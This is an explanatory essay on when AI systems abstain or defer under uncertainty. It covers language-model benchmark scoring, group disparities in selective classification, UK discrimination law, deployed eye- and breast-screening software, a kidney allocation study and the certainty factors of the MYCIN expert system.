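The safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models but raised their scores when errors were penalized. A company that advertises accuracy would therefore have a reason to leave the safeguard out. Of ten popular tests the researchers examined, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

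One proposal is to write the scoring rule into each question. Telling GPT-5 about the one-point penalty, without the safeguard, raised its score from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero even when they were told the penalty, so they would have done better by never answering. The models could adjust to the stakes, but not nearly enough. People using a chatbot also rarely say how bad a mistake would be for them.

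Developers can train models to abstain. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained on questions that each come with a sentence about the risk. The stated risk determines the reward for abstaining, which ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 of the reward for a correct answer.

### How current models score

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, tests models on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

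Claude Fable 5.1 knows the most, with 68% of its answers correct out of all questions. Since its net score is 46, it must get about 22% wrong, which leaves 10% on which it abstains or answers only in part. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures work out at roughly 59% correct and 5% wrong, with a little over a third left open. If partial answers are counted as abstentions, the two models compare like this:

| Model | Coverage | Selective risk |
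|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | about 90% | about 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 63% | about 7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a correct one, and Gemini 4 Carbon is better if the penalty is larger.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the first version in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above zero. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later reached 44 on that version, according to Artificial Analysis. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate": of the questions a model doesn't get right, the share it answers wrongly instead of abstaining. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the first version, at 1%. A model can achieve this by answering hardly any questions, so a low hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the model's coverage, the share of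 questions it answers.

The same problem affects tests made up only of questions without an answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports asking 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowing the answer "NA". Individual models still classified between 0.5% and 92% of the species. gpt-5-nano did best, ahead of the larger GPT-5, but a program that always answered "NA" would have beaten both.

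AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions leave out a fact that the answer depends on. For example, a question might ask for a child's dose of a medicine without giving the child's weight. *PhantomBench* (2026) summarises the results as showing that extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

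A model's uncertainty about its answer may also be the wrong signal for recognising unanswerable questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that recognising them requires a different measurement from avoiding wrong answers. For example, a model can assign high confidence to a typical dose even when it should not give one.

### When abstention widens the gap

An average error rate can improve while some people are worse served. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five collections of photographs, X-rays and texts where models were known to rely on a misleading shortcut. For instance, patients with fluid around the lungs often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with fluid but no tube, who most need the diagnosis because nobody has treated them yet.

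The researchers grouped the examples in each collection by correct answer and whether the shortcut was present, then gradually raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy rose on all five collections. On a set of sentence pairs, where the model had to judge whether one sentence followed from the other, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 65% to 75%. Accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. On photographs of celebrities, where the model had to identify hair colour, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more. On the other three collections, including the X-rays, that group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

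Abstention can lower a group's accuracy because it removes only the model's low-confidence answers. In a pool of 1,000 applicants, for example, 100 might belong to a minority for which the model predicts poorly.

| | Majority (900) | Minority (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 760 | 40 |
| Confident and wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Unsure, would be right | 60 | 20 |
| Unsure, would be wrong | 60 | 10 |
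| Accuracy without abstention | 91% | 60% |
| Accuracy with abstention | 97% | 57% |

Overall accuracy rises from 88% to 94%. A bank that looked only at this figure would miss that the model is *confidently* wrong about 30 minority applicants, whose files no one reviews. The model does send other minority applicants to a person, but it would have judged most of them correctly.

Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but spread its abstentions without regard to group. Each real system did substantially worse for the worst-served group than its hypothetical counterpart. The researchers deliberately chose data with known shortcuts, so their results can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. Still, the results give every deployer a reason to draw a separate risk-coverage curve for each group.

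A training method that concentrates on the group with the highest error helped. It brought the groups' accuracies close together before any abstention, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires data on each person's group during training, though not when the model makes a decision, and many organisations don't hold that data.

### Abstention under UK discrimination law

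Sending a person's case to review may also disadvantage them, even if the eventual decision is correct. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine this under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They imagine a lender and a social media company, each with a model that is less certain about some groups because its training data represent them poorly. These groups might include people with limited credit histories in lending, and queer users or people of colour on social media, whose harmless posts automated filters tend to flag.

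The paper compares two ways of handling low confidence. *Selective abstention* hides the uncertain prediction, and the loan officer or moderator decides without it. *Selective friction* shows her the prediction with a warning that the model's confidence is low, to make her slow down and think. When confidence is high, both methods show her only the prediction.

Under the Act, *direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. With narrow exceptions, it has no defence, even if the motive was good. A confidence threshold doesn't refer to race or sex, so a claimant would have to show that low confidence is a proxy for one of them. UK courts have traditionally required an "exact correspondence" between the proxy and the characteristic, which will be hard to prove when a model is only unsure about women more often than about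 men.

*Indirect discrimination* is an easier claim to make. The claimant shows that a rule that applies to everyone, here the threshold, puts her group at a particular disadvantage. Courts have accepted delay and extra scrutiny as disadvantages. The lender can then defend the rule as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim, such as accurate lending, but not if a less discriminatory way was available. Sargeant and colleagues think abstention would probably fail this test because the lender could have used friction.

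Umang Bhatt and Holli Sargeant, who helped write the paper, had suggested a year earlier that organisations block uncertain outputs. The paper's argument for showing them instead is that an officer can then weigh the model's uncertainty against what she knows about the applicant. Showing them also leaves a record of what the model predicted and whether she agreed.

Friction counts as the less discriminatory alternative only if it leads to fairer decisions, and Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that this still has to be shown. They ran no experiment of their own. With the same threshold, both methods single out the same applicants, so friction doesn't remove the extra scrutiny. A hurried officer may read "low confidence" as a mark against the applicant, or just accept the prediction. The paper cites research by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang which found that a few decision-makers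 improved on an algorithm by overriding it, while most overrides were no better than chance or favoured groups already better off.

Human review may even help the group that gets more of it, for example when a moderator recognises slang that the model misread. The paper accepts that this must be decided case by case, so its broader statement that abstention is "not a lawful solution" is too strong. Its analysis supports the narrower conclusion that a deployer who uses a threshold without checking whom it flags takes a legal risk.

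Setting a different confidence threshold for each group may not be a solution. Sargeant and colleagues warn that explicitly taking group membership into account can itself be direct discrimination. This is a reason to improve the model for the worst-served group, or collect better data about it, rather than adjust the threshold afterwards.

### Pretended uncertainty

All of this assumes that the model's doubt is genuine, but an institution could fake it, as Stephan Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Confidential Guardian* (2025). A lender that didn't want customers from a certain neighbourhood could make its model appear unsure about them, then leave their applications waiting for a review that never comes. This would look like caution to outsiders, and the lender would never have to refuse anyone.

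The researchers show that this is technically feasible and propose a check. An auditor chooses reference cases with known outcomes and compares the model's confidence scores with how often the model is right. If it is right about 95% of the applicants from one neighbourhood but reports only 60% confidence in those decisions, the scores are too low. To stop the lender from inventing scores, the check uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. This lets the lender prove that the scores came from the model it actually uses while keeping the model secret.

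The auditor can detect suppressed confidence only for the kinds of people included in the reference cases, so a lender has an interest in who selects those cases. The check is designed to expose artificially low confidence. A model with low confidence about women because its training data included few female borrowers would also pass, provided that its confidence matched its accuracy, and the women would still wait longer for their loans.

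## Whether deployed systems abstain

A model's ability to abstain helps a patient or loan applicant only if the organisation using the model has switched that ability on. The fullest records of abstention in daily use come from medicine, especially screening for *diabetic retinopathy*, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early. A nurse or technician photographs the back of each eye, and software checks the images for signs such as blocked or leaking blood vessels. If the software can't assess an image, it labels it "ungradable" or of insufficient quality and gives no diagnosis.

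This is abstention because of unreadable input, which differs from abstention because of an uncertain judgement. Chow's rule would refer a case to a person when health and disease looked about equally likely. A quality check tests only whether the photograph is good enough to read, so a sharp photograph of a borderline case passes and gets a definite grade.

### How often software refuses an eye photograph

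IDx-DR, which examines eye photographs in primary care clinics, was the first autonomous diagnostic AI system authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Abramoff and colleagues (2018) reported the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes. The software could read the images of 96.1% of participants, so it abstained on about 4%. Its operators had completed standard training before the study, which probably reduced the number of bad photographs.

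Refusals can be much more common in ordinary clinics. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, studied ARDA, a Google system that has screened more than 600,000 patients in the state of Tamil Nadu. They randomly sampled 4,537 photographs, one per patient, from 45 sites, and three American eye doctors graded each one. ARDA refused to grade 20.9% of the photographs for retinopathy, while the doctors found only 13.1% unreadable, so it must have refused at least 351 that they could read. The sample includes only photographs on which the three doctors reached a consensus, so the rates across all patients may differ somewhat.

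Part of this gap is deliberate. ARDA uses one model to check image quality and another to grade the disease, the separated design that Hendrickx and colleagues describe. The quality threshold is strict to make the later diagnoses more accurate, and Brant and colleagues note that each institution could in principle change it. Among the photographs it graded, ARDA correctly identified 97.0% of severe cases. It rated the other four as moderate, which also led to a referral.

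ARDA refused 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60, compared with 14.9% from younger patients, so older patients were more than twice as likely to leave without a diagnosis. Brant and colleagues suggest this may be because older patients more often have clouded eyes or pupils that don't widen fully. Human graders also found older patients' photographs harder to read, so the software alone isn't responsible for the difference.

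Staff could take up to three photographs of each eye and, if none was readable, use drops to widen the pupils. A patient with even one ungradable eye got a referral. These records therefore show that abstention was in use and led to a set next step. They count only referrals, so they don't show how many of these patients saw a specialist.

Refusal rates vary widely between programmes. The scoping review *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* found several studies of deployed systems in which 3% to 24% of images were ungradable. In another study it covers, the software refused 36% of images, while an ophthalmologist refused 16%. The software also judged that 41% of images needed a referral, compared with 24% under manual diagnosis. A clinic with few specialists may struggle to see the extra patients.

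### Where refused patients go

In Thailand, changing what happened after the software refused to give a result helped patients more than changing the software might have. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses using Google's eye-screening system at eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The nurses had previously sent photographs to a specialist elsewhere and waited up to ten weeks for an answer. The software could in principle give one in less than ten minutes.

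According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The model had learned from high-quality scans, but nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected scans that they believed showed no disease.

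Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that 8% to 39% of images were rejected in Thailand. Lighting differed between clinics, so an average could hide a clinic where images were routinely rejected.

Under the old process, a specialist looked at the photograph while the patient stayed at home. When the software refused an image, the patient had to travel without that review. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Emma Beede, a Google researcher who led the fieldwork, explains that her team then changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. The software could still refuse as many images as before, but fewer patients had to make an unnecessary trip. Beede does not say how many trips this saved, and her account comes from the company that built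 the system.

Human review was more extensive in a larger Thai study of the same system, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022). As a safety measure, retina specialists checked every image, including those the software had graded. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred for eye disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images, so the share referred for ungradable images was at most 31.5%.

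The meaning of a system's accuracy also depends on what happens after it refuses a case. *From validation to public health impact* (2026) cites a synthesis of 34 real-world studies in which eye-screening software caught 94% of the patients who had the disease (its sensitivity), but this figure covers only gradable images.

Suppose 1,000 people with retinopathy come for screening and the software abstains on 200 of them. It catches 94% of the other 800, or 752. If a specialist then examines and diagnoses all 200, the programme catches 952 people. If half of them never see a specialist, it catches 852, or 85%. The software's sensitivity is 94% in both cases, so a health ministry also needs to know the abstention rate and how many of those patients get examined.

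### Rigid checks and missing ones

Some systems abstain for reasons that have little to do with image quality. IDx-DR requires two images of each eye, so it cannot assess a patient who has only one eye. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports that IDx-DR could not analyse 7.8% of patients because of missing images. RetCAD, a rival program, accepts between one and eight images and can assess a single eye. It could not analyse 5.7% of patients.

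Strict input rules also encourage workarounds. Researchers in Oslo tested EyeArt, another eye-screening program, which reported both eyes as ungradable if it couldn't read one of them. According to *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading*, they got around this by uploading the same images for both eyes. This was reasonable in a study of how well the software grades photographs, but a clinic that did it routinely would have reports on eyes that nobody had examined.

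Other programs warn about a bad photograph but grade it anyway. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, describes a system that prompts the user to retake a poor image but has no "ungradable" result. If the retake is no better, or the user ignores the prompt, the patient still gets a grade. In *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, clinicians could not grade the images of eight people. The software flagged the images of six of them as poor quality but still produced a result for each. The researchers advised referring patients whose images get such a flag, which would turn the warning into abstention by leaving the decision to the clinic.

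A program may also have a refusal option and rarely use it. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes a trial at a community health centre in Moga, India, where human graders found 50 of 686 eyes unreadable and the software flagged only four of those 50. Twenty-one of the 50 had cataracts, which cloud the lens and can hide the retina from the camera, and the software accepted the images of all 21.

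The three studies that compare software with human graders show errors in both directions.

| Study | Refused by the software | Unreadable to people |
|---|---|---|
| ARDA in Tamil Nadu | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| One study in the scoping review | 36% | 16% |
| Community health centre in Moga | 0.6% | 7.3% |

The mismatch in Tamil Nadu may have led patients to make trips they didn't need, while the one in Moga could have sent a patient home reassured by a grade based on an unreadable image. A low refusal rate is therefore good only if the accepted images were readable.

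### Abstaining from uncertain judgements in breast screening

PRAIM, a German breast-screening study, provides the clearest evidence of abstention over uncertain judgements in routine use. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites and reported the results in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays independently. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to call her back for further tests.

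The software, Vara MG, labels only the examinations it scores with confidence. One model picks out those that look clearly normal, which get a "normal" tag in the radiologist's worklist. Another picks out those that look highly suspicious. The software shows nothing for these at first, but if the radiologist finds no sign of cancer, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. The remaining examinations get neither a tag nor an alert.

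| Software's result | Examinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 262,055 | 56.7% |
| Highly suspicious | 7,099 | 1.5% |
| No label | 192,664 | 41.7% |

The thresholds behind these shares came from older German screening data, where they produced about 60% normal tags and 1.5% alerts. The results in use were close to that. Radiologists still read every examination, so the software decided none of these cases and its coverage, in the sense used for Chow's rule, was zero. When it abstained, it withheld advice from the radiologists but did not change which examinations they had to read.

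Radiologists also got no explicit message that the software was unsure. An examination without a "normal" tag could be uncertain or highly suspicious, and the radiologist could not tell which before giving her own verdict. This reduces the risk that she will simply follow the software. It also means that the fourth stage of implementation, "received", is only partly met, although the third, "switched on", is well documented.

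After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. Similar proportions of women were called back, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so examinations were not assigned at random. Some radiologists used it for examinations tagged normal, then switched to another program for the rest. The researchers corrected for this statistically, and several alternative analyses gave similar results.

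Even so, the comparison is between using the software and not using it. Measuring the effect of abstention would require comparing Vara MG with a version that labelled every examination. The extra cancers detected may be due more to the alerts, which led to 204 diagnoses, than to abstention on doubtful cases.

The "normal" tags were usually right. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of the 262,055 women with this tag, or about one in 5,800, compared with one in 160 among all the women in the study. The software and the radiologists may both have missed some cancers, which will appear only in follow-up.

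Among examinations tagged normal, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 when they used the software and 2.3 per 10,000 when they did not see the tag. The tag may have made them less watchful. But these rates are based on only 20 and 25 cancers, and the comparison doesn't correct for radiologists' choices about which cases to read with the software, so the difference could also come from chance or from those choices.

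The tags did save time. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on those with no label. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if the software alone had cleared the tagged cases and deferred all others to people, radiologists would have had 56.7% less to read, and the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. But that arrangement would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists using the software detected despite a "normal" tag.

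### A business system with one threshold

A company can run an abstention rule for a long time without learning whether it works. *Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) describes an example. A language model reads the documents about a completed business case one at a time and, for each, either chooses the reason for the case's outcome from a fixed list or returns "insufficient evidence".

A rule then combines the answers. A document counts for 1.0 if it is long enough and the model supports its answer with a rationale grounded in the text, or 0.3 if it is long enough but lacks that rationale. Short documents count for nothing, except that the label for unresponsiveness earns 0.3. The system gives a reason when the total reaches 1.0 and otherwise abstains, so one long enough document with a grounded rationale is enough, as are four without one. These numbers were set by hand and have not been fitted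 to data.

A company has enabled a rule that makes its system abstain when the evidence is weak, rather than when a file is unreadable. The rule uses a single threshold that isn't based on a probability, and it has no middle band for doubtful cases. When the system abstains, the case has no stated reason, and the rule doesn't pass it to a named person. In one configuration, the system also fills gaps with the most common reason among earlier cases that had a similar number of documents. An operator who sees only the final label could mistake this default for a finding.

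Wu could not draw a risk-coverage curve for the system. The team began with 1,000 labelled cases, but only 162 passed its filters. It set aside 129 of those for calibration, which left 33 for the final test. The filters had removed every case on which the system should have abstained, namely those where the correct answer was that nobody could determine the reason.

The test therefore rewards guessing, as most language-model tests do. When gaps were filled with the most common reason, the system found 55% of the correct reasons, up from 46%, but the share of its stated reasons that were correct fell from 82% to 77%. With only 33 cases, neither change is reliable.

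Wu also identifies a flaw that makes the rule answer too often when there are many documents. Suppose a particular reason is correct in one case in five, and a document names it 90% of the time when it is correct and 20% of the time when it isn't. The starting odds that the reason is correct are 1 to 4. Each document that names the reason multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each document that doesn't multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8.

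If two of three documents name the reason, the odds are 0.25 × 4.5 × 4.5 × 1/8, or about 0.63, which is a probability of 39%. If two of six documents name it, the three extra documents that omit it divide the odds by 512, and the probability falls to about 0.1%. The system's total is the same in both cases because it adds up support and ignores documents that omit the reason. If the two documents that name the reason have grounded rationales, the system gives the reason both times.

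The calculation assumes that each document is independent evidence, which is not quite true because the model sees earlier documents while reading later ones. Wu proposes replacing the totals with properly estimated probabilities, but the running system does not use this method. The company could check for the flaw by using its existing records to test whether answers become less accurate as the number of documents grows, though Wu had not yet done so.

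### Testing deferral before anyone uses it

Researchers have measured deferral in a kidney allocation system not yet deployed. In the United States, organ procurement organisations offer a deceased donor's kidney to compatible patients in a fixed order of priority. Nearly 30% of recovered kidneys never reach a patient, many because they deteriorate during the search. An organisation can skip ahead to place a kidney faster, but this is unfair to the patients it passes over.

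Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a system to identify kidneys likely to need this faster route. It estimates p, the probability that a patient will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers count wasting a kidney as twice as bad as skipping ahead unnecessarily. Comparing expected losses, as the bank did for its loans, then shows that the kidney should stay in the normal order if p is above 2/3.

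Chow's rule treats p as known. This system also accounts for how much evidence supports p by calculating a 99% confidence interval from similar past kidneys. If 70% of 6,000 similar kidneys were accepted early, the interval runs from about 68% to 72%, which is entirely above 2/3, so the system recommends the normal order. If the same 70% came from only 60 kidneys, the interval would run from about 53% to 83%. That range includes 2/3, so either choice could be better, and the system abstains.

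Two models make this assessment separately. When they agree, or only one has enough evidence, the system makes a recommendation. It defers when both abstain or when they confidently disagree. On 21,574 kidneys held out of training, it made a recommendation for 93.5% and deferred on the other 1,393 (6.5%).

Pollack and colleagues passed the deferred kidneys to a more complex model, although in practice human experts could assess them. The experiment therefore shows how often the rule would defer, but not whether an expert under time pressure would handle these kidneys well. The study also used only old records, so it is evidence only for the second stage of implementation, "built".

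Unlike Wu, they know what happened in the deferred cases, because the records show whether anyone accepted each test kidney early. But they too left out an important group, donors whose kidneys had already gone through the faster route, because those records did not reflect the normal order. Organisations tend to use that route for kidneys they expect to be hard to place, so the share of kidneys that the system would defer in real use could differ from 6.5%.

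### What language-model vendors offer

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) provides a list of controls on language models in which to look for abstention. It classifies twenty methods of governing a model while people are using it, such as logging requests, limiting how many a customer can make and shutting the model off. The paper draws on May 2026 documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Fifteen of the twenty methods rest on technology that at least one major provider already uses in its products.

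Abstention because of uncertainty is not among the twenty. The closest is output filtering, which all four companies offer. A filter blocks an answer that breaks a content policy. Google, for example, lets customers choose how strictly to filter hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit material. These settings resemble the thresholds in Chow's rule, except that they concern whether an answer is harmful rather than how uncertain the model is. A confidently stated wrong date for a court hearing breaks no content policy, so the filter lets it through.

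Vendors may offer ways to abstain even though Ansari's list includes none, because Ansari was looking for tools to regulate powerful models after training. A customer can also build abstention on top of a vendor's model, as in the system Wu describes. Still, abstention's absence from the list suggests that people who think about governing these products have paid more attention to misuse than to uncertainty.

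Ansari's list also counts types of control rather than systems that use them. Estimating how many deployed systems abstain would require a sample of systems chosen without regard to whether they abstain, along with settings or logs for each one. The studies of eyes, breasts and kidneys cover only a few medical tasks where researchers had access to good records, so they don't show how often systems abstain when platforms moderate posts, police search for faces, universities check essays for AI writing or hospitals let software report normal chest X-rays. Language models' scores on difficult factual questions don't show this either, because they come from tests rather than from the products customers use.

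## Certainty factors in MYCIN and calibrated confidence today

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and their colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. Doctors often have to start treatment before a laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence. It indicated how strong that evidence was with certainty factors, numbers from −1 to +1.

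MYCIN used if-then rules, about 500 by the end, that its developers wrote with infectious-disease specialists. It did not learn from past cases. In one rule from Shortliffe and Buchanan's 1975 paper, if an organism is gram-positive (it holds a particular dye), round and arranged in chains, the conclusion that it is a streptococcus gets a certainty factor of 0.7.

### Why they avoided Bayes' theorem

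The standard way to update a probability is Bayes' theorem:

P(h|e) = P(h) × P(e|h) / P(e).

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "the organism is a streptococcus", and e is the evidence. P(h) is the *prior probability* of h, before anyone sees the evidence, and P(h|e) is the *posterior probability*, after they see it. P(e|h) is how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true.

Hospitals did not have enough data to estimate a full table of probabilities for MYCIN, which considered 120 organisms. Even ten yes-or-no findings per patient can combine in 1,024 ways, so the table would need more than 120,000 probabilities. Assuming that the findings are independent of one another for each organism cuts this to 1,200. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, judged that most realistic applications would still need an unmanageable number of estimates. Heckerman, in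 *The Certainty-Factor Model*, adds that the independence assumption was often inaccurate.

The other difficulty was that the specialists' judgments did not follow the rules of probability. Shortliffe and Buchanan reported that an expert who accepted a probability of 0.7 that an organism was streptococcus would refuse to give a probability of 0.3 that it was something else, although the two have to add up to 1. The findings supported streptococcus, so the expert did not see how they could also be evidence against it.

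The expert judged the evidence correctly but was mistaken about the probability. Suppose the findings raised the probability of streptococcus from 10% to 73%. The probability of another organism then fell from 90% to 27%, so the findings count against the other organisms, and the 27% is left over from the earlier doubt.

### Measures of belief and disbelief

Shortliffe and Buchanan's solution was to record the change in belief instead of the final probability. When evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis, the *measure of belief* is the rise as a share of the largest rise possible:

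MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h)).

When evidence lowers the probability, the *measure of disbelief* is the fall as a share of the largest fall possible:

MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h).

For a single piece of evidence, one of the two is always zero. The certainty factor is the difference, CF = MB − MD.

In the streptococcus example, the probability rises by 63 percentage points out of a possible 90, so MB is 0.7, MD is 0 and CF is 0.7. The probability of another organism falls by the same 63 points out of a possible 90, so its CF is −0.7. The expert therefore doesn't have to supply the 0.3 that seemed wrong.

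Because the probabilities needed to calculate certainty factors this way were missing, the developers instead asked specialists how much more strongly they believed a conclusion after learning the facts in the rule. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter from the developers' later book about the project, reports that the answers bunched around 0.8 and 0.2. The developers suspected that 0.8 felt less binding than 0.9. The value 0.2 was the cut-off below which the program treated a fact as unknown when applying further rules.

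The same chapter, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, defends leaving out the priors by arguing that each of many competing organisms is unlikely before any evidence is considered. If the prior is 1%, a CF of 0.7 corresponds to a posterior of about 70%. But MYCIN used the same arithmetic for yes-or-no questions, where one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 50%.

### Combining the numbers

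Heckerman illustrates the arithmetic with a burglar alarm. Mr Holmes gets a call from his neighbour Dr Watson, a practical joker, who claims to hear the alarm at Holmes's house. A second neighbour, the more reliable Mrs Gibbons, then reports it too. Under the first two rules, Watson's call supports "the alarm is ringing" with a CF of 0.5, and Mrs Gibbons's call supports it with 0.9. A third rule links a ringing alarm to a burglary with a CF of 0.99.

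Two positive certainty factors for the same conclusion, X and Y, combine as X + Y − XY. For the alarm, this gives

0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95.

Watson's call raises the certainty factor for the alarm to 0.5, and Mrs Gibbons's call adds 90% of the remaining 0.5, bringing it to 0.95. The order of the calls makes no difference. The program then multiplies 0.95 by 0.99, the certainty factor of the rule linking the alarm to a burglary, to get 0.94 for the burglary. If a rule has several conditions that must all hold, the program uses the lowest of their certainty factors in this multiplication.

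MYCIN at first handled conflicting evidence by combining all the support for a hypothesis into one number and everything against it into another, then subtracting the second from the first. Eight or nine rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 could bring the support to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 then cut the result to 0.199, just under the cut-off. One contrary finding could therefore cancel any number of supporting ones, which sometimes led the program to wrong conclusions.

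In about 1977, the developer Bill van Melle changed the formula for combining factors of opposite sign to (X + Y) / (1 − m), where m is the smaller of their absolute values. In the same example, this gives 0.199 / 0.2, or about 0.99. The new formula prevents one finding from overturning nine, but the same evidence that used to give 0.2 now gives 0.99, so a doctor could hardly have known how to read either number without knowing which version produced it.

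### Adams's objection

Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, pointed out that certainty factors can rank hypotheses in the wrong order. He considered two hypotheses that the same evidence supports:

| | Prior | Posterior | Certainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.8 | 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5 |
| Second hypothesis | 0.2 | 0.8 | (0.8 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75 |

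The first hypothesis is more probable, but the second has the higher certainty factor because the evidence changed its probability more. Both can be likely because a patient may have two conditions. A doctor who could treat only one, and who took the numbers as degrees of confidence, would choose the less likely one. Ranking hypotheses was one of MYCIN's main uses of certainty factors. The problem disappears if all the hypotheses have the same prior, and MYCIN's developers argued that it did little harm because the program selected a group of leading organisms to treat, not just the top-ranked one.

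Adams also showed that much of the model was ordinary probability theory with an unstated assumption. He derived the rule for combining two measures of belief by assuming that the findings were independent both in the whole population and within the groups with and without the disease. This assumption is strange for two signs of one disease, since the disease makes them occur together.

The assumption leaves experts little freedom. Suppose that one patient in 11 has the disease, and that the first finding, with an MB of 0.7, raises the probability to 8 in 11. If the second finding is independent in Adams's sense, it must multiply the probability by the same factor whether or not the first is present. Since the probability can't exceed 1, that factor is at most 11/8. On its own, the second finding could raise the probability from 1/11 to only 1/8, which is an MB of less than 0.04. An expert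 who gave it an MB of 0.5 would have contradicted the model, and the program would not have warned them.

### Heckerman's reading

Heckerman found a more workable interpretation in 1986, based on the *likelihood ratio*. The ratio is how often the evidence appears when the hypothesis is true, divided by how often it appears when the hypothesis is false. If people with a disease have a certain rash ten times as often as people without it, the ratio is 10. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the hypothesis after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the ratio.

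Heckerman set CF = (λ − 1)/λ for evidence in favour, where the likelihood ratio λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 for evidence against. Watson's 0.5 then means a ratio of 2, and Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 means a ratio of 10. Under Bayes' theorem, the ratios multiply to 20, which converts back to a CF of 19/20 = 0.95, the same value the combination rule gives.

A certainty factor can be far from a probability. If the chance that the alarm is ringing at any given moment is one in 1,000, the odds are 1 to 999. Multiplying them by 20 gives a probability of about 2%, although the certainty factor is 0.95. Under Shortliffe and Buchanan's original definition, the same 0.95 would correspond to a probability of about 95%. A specialist asked for a number between 0 and 1 could have had either meaning in mind, or something else.

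The reinterpretation still requires the two findings to be independent, but in a more plausible sense. They must be independent among cases where the hypothesis is true and among cases where it is false. Heckerman notes that the second condition is nearly impossible to satisfy when there are more than two possible answers.

For example, suppose half of the patients without streptococcus have organism A and half have organism B. Two findings each appear in 80% of patients with A, independently of each other, and never in patients with B. Each finding then appears in 40% of the patients without streptococcus. If the findings were independent in this group, both would appear in 16% of patients, but both appear in 32%. The formula gives the wrong answer because the findings are independent for each organism but not for the mixed group.

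### Evidence counted twice

The combination rule does not account for where evidence came from. Heckerman borrows an example about the Chernobyl disaster in which radio, television and a newspaper all report thousands of deaths. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.6, the three combine to about 0.94. But if all three journalists relied on the same telephone interview, their reports amount to one piece of evidence, and the combined factor should stay at 0.6.

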